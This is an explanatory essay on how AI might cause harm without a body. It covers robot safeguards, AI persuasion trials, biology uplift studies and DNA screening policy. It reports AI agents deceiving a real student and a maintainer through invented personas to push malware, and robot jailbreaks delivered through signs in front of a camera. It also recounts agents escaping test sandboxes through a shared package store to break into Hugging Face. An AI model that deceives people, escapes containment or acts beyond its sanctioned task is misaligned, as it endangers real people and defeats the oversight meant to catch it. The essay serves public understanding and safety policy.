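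People could lose control long before that. Binder argues that governments answer to citizens partly because they need them as taxpayers and soldiers, and that rulers funded by oil can ignore their people. "Full automation could make every state a petrostate," he writes. People could be permanently disempowered this way even if the AI isn't hostile, and a small group of owners or officials may hold the power. This would also take fewer robots than extinction would, because a government can stop depending on most of its citizens while still depending on some.

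### Which robot safeguards work on AI-driven machines

Factories have long protected workers from robots with fences, emergency stops that cut power to the motors, and limits on force and speed. These barriers have the great merit of working in the same way whatever software controls the robot. Slowing a machine down is particularly effective because the energy of a moving body rises with the square of its speed:

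$$E = \tfrac{1}{2} m v^2$$

A 70-kilogram robot carries 140 joules at two metres a second, but only 35 at one.

These safeguards work less well on a robot that walks around and makes its own decisions. A two-legged robot may fall on someone when its power is cut. A slow and gentle robot can still open the wrong valve, and an emergency stop is useless if nobody is in the building to press it. Perlo and colleagues cite several reports that injuries rose in workplaces after they introduced AI-controlled robots.

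Engineers can also put a mathematical check between the AI and the motors. One method that Perlo and colleagues list, the control barrier function, overrides any command that would take the robot too close to a danger. Suppose a robot must stay half a metre from people, and let $h$ be its distance from the nearest person minus that half metre. The check might allow only commands that satisfy

$$\frac{dh}{dt} \ge -h$$

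with distance in metres and time in seconds. With a metre to spare, the robot may approach at up to one metre a second; with ten centimetres to spare, at ten centimetres a second. It slows down as it gets closer, whatever the AI has ordered. But the guarantee is only as good as the robot's sensors, and it covers only the dangers that an engineer has thought to describe.

Protections against hijacked instructions have already failed in tests on AI-driven machines. Language models can be "jailbroken", meaning a cleverly worded request gets past their safety training. Perlo and colleagues report that four-legged robots and driving assistants built on such models have the same weakness, and that attackers could use it to make the machines run into people or set off explosives. An attacker might not need to type anything to hijack a robot foundation model, because an object or written sign placed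 in front of the camera could carry the instruction.

Testing the model before it goes into a robot does not solve this. *Position: Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model capability gains* (Goemans, Altman and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "embodiment gain" for the abilities a model acquires when a developer connects it to sensors and motors. An error that would produce a false statement in a chat window may cause a kitchen robot to move dangerously. Goemans and colleagues think model developers and robot makers would have to manage the risk together, which is difficult when one company sells the model and many others build the robots.

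Control over software updates matters more for catastrophe than any of this, because one bad update could reach every robot of the same design. Digital signatures let a robot reject software that did not come from its maker, and makers can try an update on a few machines first. But signatures would not help if an AI or a dishonest employee had access to the maker's keys, and a trial would miss a backdoor that stayed inactive until triggered. A force limit or stop circuit that no remote update can change is better protection. It is less convenient for the maker, and companies that want to improve their robots overnight will be tempted to leave it out.

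The law does not yet require much of this. In the European Union, robots fall under both the AI Act and machinery rules, and Perlo and colleagues say the overlap creates "confusing and tangled requirements". They consider existing robot rules poorly suited to highly autonomous machines that learn continuously, and recommend compulsory testing and certification. Robots would need recertifying after each major update, since the new software could behave quite differently from the version that passed.

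Limits on self-replicating production would address the doomsday scenario most directly, but they are the least developed of these safeguards. A robot that can assemble another robot is still a long way from an economy that can reproduce itself, because Optimus alone has about 10,000 parts and the scarcest one limits how fast robots can be built. Governments could license fully automated production of a few critical parts, such as chips or precision gears, or require human staff at the plants that make them. Binder estimates that reserving one task in 20 for people would barely slow growth until production had risen twentyfold. After that it would slow growth more and more, and competition between countries would add pressure to drop the requirement. It would also protect people only if those staff could recognise a dangerous order and were willing to refuse it.

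## AI that acts through people

The main answer to the objection that AI has no body is that it can get people to act for it. People's ability to recognise a dangerous order therefore matters today, as well as in future automated factories. For the same reason, RAND's team listed persuading people and hiding from them among the abilities a hostile AI would need.

An AI could get people to act for it by paying them, persuading them that its goal is worthwhile, or deceiving them about what they are doing or who is asking. An employer or a government could also put it in charge, so that staff follow its instructions as part of their job. Researchers have tested persuasion most thoroughly. Some of the best evidence on deception comes from a test that went wrong, and some evidence on payment and authority comes from a small office shop.

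### Chatbots against debating champions

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, compared AI models with increasingly skilled human persuaders in four experiments covering 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. Most of the team work at the University of Oxford or the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models.

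In the first three experiments, online survey participants rated their agreement with a position on British policy from 0 to 100. They then exchanged text messages with a stranger, typically for about 14 minutes, and rated their agreement again. Nobody told them whether the stranger was a person or an AI. A control group chatted with an AI about something neutral, which let the researchers subtract any change that would have happened anyway.

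The human persuaders included 56 debaters who had all reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. The debaters chose the issues, spent about eight paid hours preparing, and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The persuaders also included 19 canvassers from a British fundraising firm, who had typically held about 10,000 such conversations in their careers.

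| Human persuaders | Change in opinion, in points | AI's lead over them, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Randomly chosen members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The coaching let debaters practise against the AI that had beaten them and see what it would have said at any point in their old conversations. Their improvement was too small to distinguish from chance.

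Limiting the length and speed of the AI's replies worked much better. It normally wrote 294 words per reply, almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When the researchers held it to roughly the debaters' length and speed, it lost its lead over the coached debaters. It also made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37. False claims persuaded people about as well as true ones, and participants were very bad at noticing which partners had made things up.

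So the AI seems to have won by making more arguments, and the experiments show no sign of a special persuasive ability that humans lack. This is partly reassuring, because a website could limit how fast and how much an account writes. But the limit would apply to each conversation, and an AI can hold thousands at once.

In the fourth experiment, participants received a £1 bonus and could give any part of it to Save the Children after talking to an AI or a canvasser. Compared with the control group, the AI raised donations by about 21 pence per person and the canvassers by about 7 pence. Part of the AI's lead came from larger donations, since it raised the share of people who gave anything by only six percentage points more than the canvassers did.

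Most of the effect on opinions then wore off. In September 2026, five to ten months after the conversations, 2,782 of the participants rated their opinions again. In this group the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which is indistinguishable from zero. People from the donation experiment received a new pound about four and a half months later, and by then whom they had talked to made no detectable difference.

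### Why a donation is far from help with a crime

The participants legally gave a well-known charity part of a pound they had only just received. Someone who helps with a crime risks prison and usually has to keep going for days or weeks, with time to change their mind or ask a friend. An effect that mostly fades within months is a weak basis for a long conspiracy. The AI could keep talking to its helpers, but Hackenburg and colleagues don't know whether repeated conversations would sustain the effect or add to it. They also tested only strangers, so the results are weak evidence about someone who has confided in the same chatbot every evening for a year.

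Average effects can also mislead in the other direction, because a recruiter doesn't need to persuade the average person. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an AI approaches a million people with a plainly criminal proposal and one in 10,000 accepts, giving it 100 helpers. If one person in 1,000 goes to the police, there would also be 1,000 reports, or ten for every helper. Better persuasion would increase the number of helpers but have less effect on the number of reports, which come mostly from people the AI failed to convince.

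Openly recruiting people for a crime therefore attracts a lot of attention. The more serious danger is a helper who doesn't know there is anything to report.

### A student, a maintainer and two people who did not exist

In July 2026, AISI saw an AI attempt this kind of deception in an exercise that wasn't meant to test for it. The institute had asked AI agents to find a protected piece of data in a simulated network, as a security exercise. It deliberately gave the agents live internet access and, to see the models' full abilities, switched off the filters that developers normally use to block hacking.

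AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs with seven models. In 10 runs, between 25 and 28 July, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions aimed at real people and organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, both in one run. Constantin (2026) reports in *Claude Mythos 5 made fake accounts to push malware on real developers* that Mythos 5 took such actions in nine of its 43 runs. The other five models took none in their 44 runs combined.

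In the most serious case, Mythos 5 proposed a harmful change to a public piece of software unrelated to the exercise. Reuters' *AI Agent Lied To A Student* reports that Sinan Can Demir, a computer science student in Texas looking for projects to improve his résumé, spotted the hidden malware and posted a warning. The agent, posing as the developer who had written the change, replied that it was harmless. A second invented person, supposedly an engineer in Germany, agreed and pressed the software's maintainer to accept the change.

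Demir told Reuters that the replies "made me second-guess whether I was wrongly accusing someone". He checked his suspicion with Claude, Anthropic's own chatbot, and stood by the warning. The maintainer then rejected the change. According to The Record, the agent had tried to time its fake endorsements so they would look like independent opinions.

Other attempts also failed. Agents sent messages and files to real people to try to get them, or their AI coding tools, to run malicious code, and one suspicious recipient opened the code in a sealed-off environment. One agent left public messages offering to work with other agents on the exercise, and later agents found and used the accounts it had left behind. AISI has found no resulting harm, but it says that in several cases harm was narrowly avoided and that avoiding it depended on human vigilance.

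Nobody had told the agents to deceive anyone. They were still trying to finish the exercise. A mistake in the instructions had made that nearly impossible in some runs, but similar behaviour also occurred in runs without the mistake. AISI warns that it saw only a few events under unusual conditions and cannot say how common such behaviour would be elsewhere.

It is also unclear whether Mythos 5 understood that its targets were real. To find out, the researchers later replayed the attack from various points. Tech Times UK's *AI Showed No Mercy, Continuing Its Cyberattack* (2026) reports that in Anthropic's replays from the middle or later stages, the model stopped on its own only 2% of the time. When researchers added evidence that the developers were real people, it stopped in 5% of replays. The model often reasoned as if its targets were part of a simulation even when the evidence showed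 otherwise. AISI could not tell whether this reasoning caused the behaviour or merely justified what the model was already doing, though the distinction matters little to the people targeted. According to Constantin, Anthropic says its newer models begin the same attack far less often, but that result comes from the company's own replays.

The incident is strong evidence that an AI will sometimes try to manipulate strangers without anyone asking it to. It is weaker evidence that the AI would succeed. Demir and the maintainer could read the code, and Demir could get a second opinion in minutes, but a courier who agrees to deliver a sealed box can't check what it is for.

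### Running a shop with human hands

A plan that depends on helpers also needs someone to manage them for weeks or months. In 2025 Anthropic and Andon Labs, a company that tests AI systems, tried Claude in that role. Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes the first phase, in which Claude Sonnet 3.7 ran a small shop in the company's San Francisco office for about a month while people did the physical work. Willison, in *Project Vend*, quotes its instructions, which were to make a profit by stocking products from wholesalers and to avoid going bankrupt. Claude could search the web, keep notes and talk to customers through the office messaging system.

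The AI lost money, and Anthropic says employees talked it into selling goods, particularly tungsten cubes, far below cost. At one point the AI claimed to be a human wearing a blue blazer.

For the second phase, the company switched to newer models and put an AI "chief executive" in charge of the shopkeeper. The Decoder reports that direct discounts fell by about 80%, giveaways halved, and the shop began to make money, but that adding the chief executive had mixed results. Because the company made both changes in the same phase, it is hard to tell which one caused the improvement.

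In the shop, people influenced the AI, the reverse of what discussions of AI persuasion tend to imagine. An AI that depends on hired strangers has to detect when they overcharge, lie about having done the work or keep the money, without being able to go and look. Anthropic's staff were unusually mischievous customers, so ordinary ones might have been easier to handle. But Andon Labs had agreed in advance to help, and the AI shopkeeper never had to find and keep reliable workers.

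Both phases are also old by the standards of this field. They give reason to doubt that the models of 2025 could have run a large secret operation, but much less reason to doubt that later models could. An agent with money would not need a special service to hire people, because couriers, freelancers and contract manufacturers already work for customers they never meet.

Authority over people would remove most of the remaining difficulties. Staff whose employer tells them to work for an AI are already on the payroll and expect instructions without a full explanation, so the AI doesn't have to raise money, win anyone over or conceal that it exists. The AI shopkeeper in San Francisco had this advantage on a tiny scale, but its authority wasn't permanent, because Anthropic could have closed the shop at any time. Authority is therefore the most likely route to gradual disempowerment, and the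 least useful for a sudden attack as long as the employer pays attention.

### How many helpers can keep a secret

Critics can fairly say that every additional helper is another person who might refuse or talk. If each of $n$ helpers has the same chance $r$ of reporting the plan, and they decide independently, the chance that nobody reports it is

$$P = (1-r)^n$$

If each helper independently has a 5% chance of exposing a plan, the plan stays secret about 60% of the time with 10 helpers and about 0.6% of the time with 100.

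Defenders of these scenarios reply that the helpers need not know the plan. One person rents a storeroom, another receives a delivery, and a third repairs a pump, all for ordinary wages. If dividing the work this way cuts each helper's chance of reporting to 0.1%, a plan with 100 helpers has about a 90% chance of staying secret, and one with 1,000 helpers has about a 37% chance.

This reply is right about the arithmetic, but dividing up the work also creates problems. Workers who don't know the purpose of a job can't tell when they have made a mistake that matters, so the AI has to catch every mistake itself, from a distance. Some steps also look suspicious however small they are. For instance, a helper who tries to buy a restricted chemical runs into the supply-chain controls that Xing described.

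The helpers don't decide independently, either. Demir's public warning reached the maintainer before the software's users were in danger, and news of one arrest could make a hundred couriers reconsider a strange job. Such warnings protect people only if they have time to spread. Splitting a plan among helpers who don't know its purpose therefore suits an attack that does all its damage at once much better than one that takes months.

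In Larsen's example, an AI tricks a scientist into building and releasing a virus. This requires one well-placed person instead of a hundred, but a scientist with the skill to build a virus is also better qualified than almost anyone to recognize what it is. A plan with fewer helpers requires each of them to know more, unless the AI can do the difficult parts itself.

### Checks on accounts, money and orders

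A bank or hiring platform that processes all the payments could notice that a plan is odd even if it looks harmless to every helper. It might see, for example, that one customer is renting storerooms, buying pumps and paying strangers in six cities. Limiting an agent's daily spending and requiring human approval before it pays someone new would also give people time to ask questions. An AI supervisor may not be a good substitute for that human, given the mixed record of the shop's chief executive. Payment controls also would not have prevented the attack that Demir stopped, because the agent was seeking free help.

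Identity checks are more relevant to that case. GitHub, where it happened, had some, but Mythos 5 got past them. GitHub later suspended the invented accounts. Stricter checks, like those for opening a bank account, would make it much harder to invent a crowd of supporters. They would also shut out people with good reasons to stay anonymous, and they would fail if an AI paid a real person to open the account.

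Requiring an AI to disclose that it is an AI may do little to limit its influence, since Hackenburg and colleagues note that labelling messages as AI-generated has not been found to make them less persuasive. Disclosure would help more where one program poses as several people. Demir would have known that his two opponents were software and that their agreement with each other was not evidence. But a deceptive agent won't disclose this voluntarily, and the AI shopkeeper claimed to be human without planning to deceive anyone. The duty to disclose therefore has to fall on the company that runs the agent and the platform that gives it an account.

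Naming a person who answers for each agent would give victims somebody to complain to and companies a reason to be careful. But without live monitoring, that person would mostly find out about misbehaviour afterwards. AISI's own conduct is a fair test, because it was clear who was responsible for the agents. Staff began reviewing the activity within minutes of a security alert on 28 July and stopped every run within an hour. However, the unsanctioned behaviour had begun on 25 July, and the alert came from general network monitoring because nobody had set up a system to watch the exercise live. AISI is now building one.

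All of these measures still rely in some cases on a worker questioning an instruction that looks wrong. Demir risked little more than embarrassment, although he was using GitHub to impress employers after more than 20 internship rejections. An employee who questions an order from the company's AI system may risk her job, particularly if the same system assesses her work. She needs the right to stop a task until a human manager has checked it, and a way to report suspicions without going through the AI.

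## AI help in the biology laboratory

An AI that needed human help in the laboratory would take a risk by deceiving experts. Novices would be safer for it to use if it could teach them the work, and a terrorist with no training could use the same lessons. RAND's team could not rule out extinction by engineered disease, so a lot depends on how much laboratory skill AI can supply.

In the largest public trial so far, AI gave novices little or no help in completing laboratory work. But the trial used models from mid-2025, and AI may be more helpful to people with laboratory experience.

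### A trial with 153 novices

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, recruited 153 people from the Boston area with very little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. They randomly assigned 77 to use the internet and AI models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and the other 76 to use the internet alone. The participants worked independently in a fully equipped laboratory, in four-hour sessions over eight weeks in the summer of 2025.

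Together, the participants' five tasks resembled the process of building a virus from its known genetic sequence. Participants had to measure small volumes of liquid accurately, keep human cells alive, assemble pieces of DNA, produce a harmless virus and measure genetic material. The middle three tasks formed the core of the trial. Staff gave safety training but no instructions for the tasks, and participants had to pick the right materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. They could try each task as often as they liked.

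The main measure was how many people completed all three core tasks.

| | With AI | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| The team's assumption when planning the trial | 40.4% | 18.8% |
| Forecast by specialists and superforecasters | 27.0% | 12.0% |
| Actual result | 5.2% (4 of 77) | 6.6% (5 of 76) |

The specialists and superforecasters (people with an unusually good record of predicting events) expected AI to more than double the success rate. They also overestimated how well people would do without it. This is a reason for caution about expert opinion on AI and biological weapons, much of which is based on the same kind of guess.

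The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body set up by AI companies, helped fund the trial and would presumably welcome a reassuring result. But the result would have been hard to bias, because the researchers registered their main measure before the work began and the staff who assessed the samples did not know which group had produced them.

### What nine successes can show

Only nine people completed the core tasks. If two more people in the AI group had succeeded, that group would have come out ahead.

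Suppose AI really doubled a novice's chance of success. The two groups were almost the same size, so each success would have about a two-in-three chance of coming from the AI group. The chance that this group would still produce four or fewer of the nine successes is

$$\sum_{k=0}^{4}\binom{9}{k}\left(\tfrac{2}{3}\right)^{k}\left(\tfrac{1}{3}\right)^{9-k} \approx 0.14$$

or about one in seven. If AI tripled the chance of success, the same calculation gives about one in 20. The result is therefore decent evidence against a tripling but rather weak evidence against a doubling. It is also compatible with AI having made people worse at the work. Hong and colleagues' own 95% interval runs from 0.24 to 2.62 times the success rate of the internet group.

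The team also combined all five tasks in a statistical model and estimated that AI made success at a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. Under this model, the probability that AI helped at all was 85.5%. The team had not planned this analysis, so it deserves less weight, but it makes better use of the data from people who completed only some of the tasks.

The clearest sign of a benefit came from growing cells. About 69% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55% of the internet group, and the AI group took about six days less on average. The AI group was also ahead at 21 of the 22 smaller steps tracked. That count overstates its advantage, because everyone who reaches a late step has already passed the early ones, so a single early lead is counted many times.

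The models of mid-2025 most likely gave novices modest help, mainly in getting started. Even at the top of the interval, 2.62 times the internet group's success rate, only about 17% of novices would succeed. But five people with almost no experience completed the core tasks without any AI, which suggests that a lack of training is not a reliable barrier.

### Why test scores promised more

AI models had done far better on written tests. According to METR (2026), a research organisation that tests AI systems, OpenAI's o3 beat 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in the experts' own specialties. The AI group in the trial had access to o3.

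The best-known test of this kind is the Virology Capabilities Test, which has 279 questions about practical laboratory problems, written and reviewed by virology experts. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which describes a newer AI model, says that experts scored 21.1% on the 107 questions that don't need images. A model could therefore score well above the experts on these questions and still get most of them wrong. The report cautions that the test measures knowledge and doesn't show whether someone could carry out a biological attack from start to finish.

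Novices also do well on written tests when they have AI. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026), novices answered biology questions at a computer. Those with AI were roughly four times as accurate as those with only the internet, and they outperformed experts.

Novices can get good answers from AI when somebody else has written the question, but in a laboratory they first have to notice that something is wrong and then describe it. A beginner who can't see that cells look unhealthy won't ask why they are dying. Biologists call this kind of skill tacit knowledge, because people normally learn it by watching and doing. It includes handling cells without contaminating them and judging by eye whether they are growing well.

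Participants in both groups rated YouTube as the most helpful resource, ahead of any single AI model. Over the eight weeks, people with AI became less convinced that it was helping, while people without it became more convinced that it would have helped. The AI group asked for its first materials sooner but did not choose the right ones more often. The models often gave wrong DNA sequences and recommended the wrong supplies, mistakes that a novice has little chance of spotting.

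But a lack of tacit knowledge slows people down more than it stops them. The researchers had expected growing cells to be hard, because scientists traditionally learn it from a mentor, but more than half of the people who had only the internet succeeded.

The trial also partly tests Eric Xing's comparison of virus-building to Lego without instructions. AI supplied the instructions and most people still failed, which supports him. The trial couldn't test his other argument, about supply-chain controls, because the laboratory provided the equipment, the materials and ready-made pieces of DNA. The researchers also simplified some tasks and never asked anyone to join them into one process. A real attacker would have to get the supplies, do the tasks in full and join them together, but could take longer than eight weeks and get help from other people.

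The trial also fell far short of testing an extinction scenario. Participants were reproducing something scientists already know how to make, not designing the far deadlier combination of pathogens in RAND's scenario.

### Help for people who already have the skill

A trial with novices may miss the people AI helps most. Suppose, with invented numbers, that AI makes anyone 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a difficult project. A novice's chance rises from 5% to 7%, while a trained scientist's rises from 50% to 70%, a gain ten times as large in percentage points. The factor may also be larger for scientists, because they can catch the AI's mistakes and ask better questions.

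An Anthropic report describes researchers who ask Claude for help with work on viruses and toxins, according to Scripps News. OpenAI worked with Red Queen Bio, a biosecurity start-up, to test whether GPT-5 could improve a standard method of copying DNA. The model improved the method over several rounds of experiments by proposing changes and analysing the results.

OpenAI's project used GPT-5 for molecular cloning, the field in which the trial's AI group struggled most. The participants also had access to GPT-5, but only for about the last two weeks. More importantly, OpenAI's project sent the results of each experiment back to the model, so even a wrong suggestion provided useful information, whereas a confused beginner who followed one usually just wasted a week.

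AI can also help design organisms. The Straits Times' *Britain plans safeguards to stop terrorists using AI for bioweapons*, published in August 2026, mentions a New York Times report that scientists had used AI to create new kinds of viruses. This weakens the claim that AI can only repeat what is in its training data. It is much weaker evidence that AI could cause a plague, because those scientists had laboratories where they could test which designs worked. Designing a virus that functions is also easier than designing one that spreads well among people, since nobody can measure human transmission at a laboratory bench.

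Hong and colleagues warn against treating their trial as an estimate of the worst case. They note that newer, specialised biology systems make fewer errors in analysing DNA and planning experiments, two of the main weaknesses of the models they tested. Nobody appears to have published a similar laboratory trial with 2026 models, so it is unclear how much of the gap between test scores and practical results remains. AI has improved quickly since mid-2025, so the old result is a poor basis for assuming that novices will continue to fail.

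### When software runs the experiments

An automated laboratory, one of Soares's possible routes to catastrophe, could remove the need for skilled manual work. Its software controls machines that move liquids, heat samples and take measurements.

Automation would greatly speed up experiments that can run side by side. A facility that ran a thousand week-long experiments at a time could complete 86,400 in 87 batches, or about 20 months, while a single bench would need centuries. But automation can't shorten an experiment that takes a week because cells need a week to grow. If each experiment depends on the result of the last, 50 of them would still take almost a year, however many machines the laboratory has.

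Greater intelligence would help most by letting an AI understand biology better and so need fewer rounds of experiments. Some facts would still have to come from experiments, as Pinker argues, but nobody knows how many a much better scientist would need. The number that human scientists run is a poor guide, because they often repeat others' unpublished work.

Automated laboratories also need people to load materials, repair machines, remove waste and pay the bills. These people could notice a strange project, though perhaps not if each part looked like ordinary medical research. The danger would grow if companies offered complete experiments to customers they had never met and stopped checking their orders.

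### Refusals and filters

An attacker's first barrier is the AI model itself, which developers train to refuse dangerous requests. Many developers also add classifiers, separate programs that check questions and answers and block the hazardous ones. The trial's models ran without classifiers, so the trial measured how much the models could help but did not test how well classifiers work.

Other evidence on these safeguards is discouraging. Zhang and colleagues found that novices gained a lot of biological knowledge from AI "despite existing model safeguards". According to The Straits Times, The New York Times reported in April 2026 that chatbots had told scientists how to make and use biological weapons. Those scientists could judge the answers, but a novice might not be able to tell a working answer from a useless one. That safeguard depends on chatbots giving wrong answers, so it will weaken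 as models improve.

Filters can't easily separate dangerous questions from legitimate ones because a vaccine researcher and a terrorist may ask the same thing. Suppose a company receives a million questions about viruses in a day, ten of them from would-be attackers. A filter that blocks 90% of the attackers' questions and 1% of everyone else's would stop nine questions from attackers and about 10,000 from honest users. Developers can block fewer honest users by checking who researchers are and giving them fuller access, but a dishonest employee of a real laboratory would get that access too.

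A company's filters also work only on the models it runs itself. Once it releases a model for anyone to download, users can run it without the filter and retrain it to stop refusing. Refusals and classifiers are worth having because they stop careless and impatient people, but they are a weak defence against a determined group.

### Checks on DNA orders

DNA suppliers are a better place for a barrier. Someone who wants to build a virus from its genetic sequence needs physical DNA, however good an AI's advice is, and most people would have to buy it.

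In *It’s Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System*, Gammack explains how DNA suppliers like his own company screen orders. They compare each order with databases of known pathogens and toxins. If they find a worrying match, they investigate the customer, the customer's institution and the intended use before deciding whether to make the DNA. Many suppliers follow a common set of rules, but Gammack calls the arrangement "largely an honor system". Screening costs money and delays orders, so a company that skips it can win business from companies that screen.

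Nucleic acid screening developed piecemeal. According to Epstein, Williams and Sharkey (2026), in *The evolution of the United States nucleic acid screening policies*, private companies began to act after scientists built a virus from chemicals in 2002. The American government issued its first guidance in 2010, as voluntary good practice.

Voluntary screening has left large gaps. *Compounding asymmetries in nucleic acid synthesis screening* (Zakaria, Peresson and colleagues, 2026) reports that outsiders can identify screening at only a small fraction of the more than 700 known suppliers worldwide. Some of the others may screen without saying so, and the largest suppliers handle far more orders than the smallest. The share of orders that nobody checks could therefore be much lower than the share of suppliers with no identifiable screening, but an attacker needs only one supplier that doesn't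 screen.

The White House issued a stricter policy on screening synthetic DNA orders on 5 November 2026. The Nuclear Threat Initiative, a non-profit that works on nuclear and biological dangers, describes it in *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* Anyone who receives federal money for life sciences research will have to buy synthetic DNA from certified suppliers, which must screen all but the shortest orders, verify their customers and report suspicious requests. A federal agency, the National Institute of Standards and Technology, will test the screening instead of relying on companies' own assurances. Researchers who break the rules can lose their funding for up to five years.

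The policy also covers benchtop synthesizers, machines that print DNA in a customer's own laboratory. They will have to block any job that an approved screening program has not authorised, with limited exceptions for working offline. This closes a gap, since a laboratory with its own machine doesn't need to order DNA from a supplier.

However, the policy does not take full effect until October 2027, and it binds only buyers with federal funding and the suppliers that want their business. Companies, private laboratories and individuals using their own money can still buy from suppliers that do no screening. *A risk-based framework to guide oversight of nucleic acid constructs* cites an estimate that about 25% of American research on human pathogens has no federal funding. A terrorist group would also lack federal funding, so the policy protects against one only if suppliers choose to screen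 all buyers.

Congress could make screening mandatory for all American suppliers. A bill that Senator Tom Cotton introduced in January 2026 would direct the Commerce Department to require checks on both orders and customers, according to National Law Review's *Senate Bill Would Establish Federal Biotechnology Security Framework* (2026). NTI wants Congress to combine it with a similar bill in the House and pass the result early in the next Congress.

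The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI signed an open letter in favour of compulsory screening, as FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026) reports. AI companies lose little by supporting rules for another industry, but leaders of American DNA companies, who would have to follow the rules, signed the letter too. They may also hope to burden cheaper competitors. Mehta and Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, mention the risk that companies will shape the regulations to suit themselves. The rules should be written carefully because of that risk, but it is a poor reason to leave screening voluntary.

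Europe's rules are less advanced. According to a proposal published by the Council of the EU, national screening rules are "divergent or absent". The proposed European Biotech Act would require screening and reporting for biotechnology products that could be misused, according to the legislative tracker BILL. But Mondaq's *Bridging The Gap* reported in mid-2026 that negotiations had not fully begun. Britain published guidance for companies in 2024, and by August 2026 ministers were considering a law, according to The Straits Times. Screening there was still voluntary then.

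American rules could have some effect abroad. Mehta and Hopkins suggest that foreign suppliers may adopt screening to keep American customers. The rules would have the most influence on companies that sell a lot to the United States and hardly any on those that serve only local buyers.

### Whether screening would catch the right orders

Compulsory screening would still miss some dangerous DNA orders. Comparing orders with known pathogens works well when an attacker copies one of them, but Gammack warns that AI can help design sequences that resemble nothing in nature yet keep a dangerous function. Screening programs will therefore have to predict what a piece of DNA does as well as check what it resembles.

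NTI's *Innovation Enables Responsibility* describes another approach, Google DeepMind's SynthID Bio, a method of putting a hidden watermark in AI-designed proteins without making them work less well. A DNA supplier could then recognise the design's origin. As with text watermarks, this helps only if the design program's developer uses it, and an attacker would have good reason to choose a program without it.

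Sentinel Bio, a grant-maker that helped to fund the novice trial, has goals for 2030. Joshua, Janika and Tessa (2026), in *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*, list them. More than 80% of suppliers should screen both orders and customers, and 90% should correctly identify dangerous sequences in realistic tests. If the second figure applies to the companies that screen, a dangerous order sent to a randomly chosen supplier would be caught about

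$$0.8 \times 0.9 = 72\%$$

of the time. Someone whom one company turned away could try another, which makes 72% sound inadequate. But over three attempts there would be about a 98% chance that at least one company noticed. A refusal therefore protects people much better if the supplier also tells the police, as the new American policy requires. Without reporting, a refusal only sends the customer elsewhere.

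Automated laboratories could use the same approach, verifying each customer and using a program to screen both the DNA and the planned experiment before accepting a job. The operator can see more than a DNA supplier because the instructions show how the customer plans to use the material. An AI agent placing an order should have to name a responsible person or institution, and the operator should confirm the order with them directly, since Mythos 5 has shown that an agent can invent supporters. The American policy covers DNA and the machines that print it but leaves the experiments to other rules.

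### After a pathogen escapes

If all these barriers failed, survival would depend on noticing the disease early and slowing its spread. Suppose the number of infections doubles every three days. Detecting the outbreak ten days sooner would mean about a tenth as many infected people, because

$$2^{10/3} \approx 10$$

Hospitals notice a disease when people fall ill, which would be too late for the biological weapons in *AI 2027* because they spread before causing symptoms. Laboratories that routinely check sewage for unfamiliar genetic material could detect a pathogen before anyone had symptoms. They would not need to know in advance which pathogen to look for, so they might catch a new design that DNA screening had missed.

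A vaccine alone would probably come too late. If it took 100 days to develop and infections kept doubling every three days, one case would in theory become about 10 billion, more than the world's population. If isolation, masks and clean indoor air slowed the doubling time to ten days, one case would become about 1,000 in the same period. Even then, factories would have to produce the vaccine and people would have to accept it. For vaccines to be useful against an engineered disease, governments therefore need to stock protective equipment before an outbreak starts and plan in advance how to keep essential workers at their jobs.

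## The Hugging Face break-in and other agents that left their tests

Breaking into a computer takes no laboratory, materials or helpers, so an AI's lack of a body matters less there than almost anywhere else. In July 2026, AI agents at OpenAI got out of a security test, worked together for several days and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. Nobody had asked them to do this. The break-in shows that AI agents can reach real systems without a body, but it is much weaker evidence about whether such agents could survive an attempt to switch them off.

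### A test with impossible tasks

OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks that measure how well a model can find and use weaknesses in software. In each task, an agent has to use a particular weakness to retrieve a secret string, called a flag. OpenAI had switched off the filters that normally block hacking because it wanted to see the models' full abilities. About 95% of the agents that later took part in the attack ran on an experimental model that OpenAI never planned to release and had trained to be persistent and to cooperate with other agents. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, a public model.

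Each agent worked in a sandbox, an isolated virtual computer that was supposed to have no route to the internet or to other agents. But agents sometimes need to install software, so OpenAI let them use an internal store of software packages. Many sandboxes shared this store, which could reach the internet to fetch new packages.

Many of the tasks had no solution. The test's designers estimate that agents can't solve 30% to 40% of them in the permitted way. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), none of the company's models had ever solved 198 of the 898, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed with one another during the incident. A task from the unsolved group was therefore

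$$\frac{0.93/198}{0.07/700} \approx 47$$

times as likely to come up as one of the other 700. Agents with solvable tasks had little reason to look for help, while agents with impossible ones kept trying riskier things. OpenAI has since begun to reward models for recognising a broken task and stopping, which is a cheap remedy for this particular cause.

### Warnings from May onwards

The trouble began two months earlier, during training. On 12 May an agent left a note in the software store asking other agents to upload a missing file it needed. Others found the note the next day and began to leave their own. By 26 May, according to OpenAI's technical report, agents had reached the internet through the store. An internal team saw some of this at about that time.

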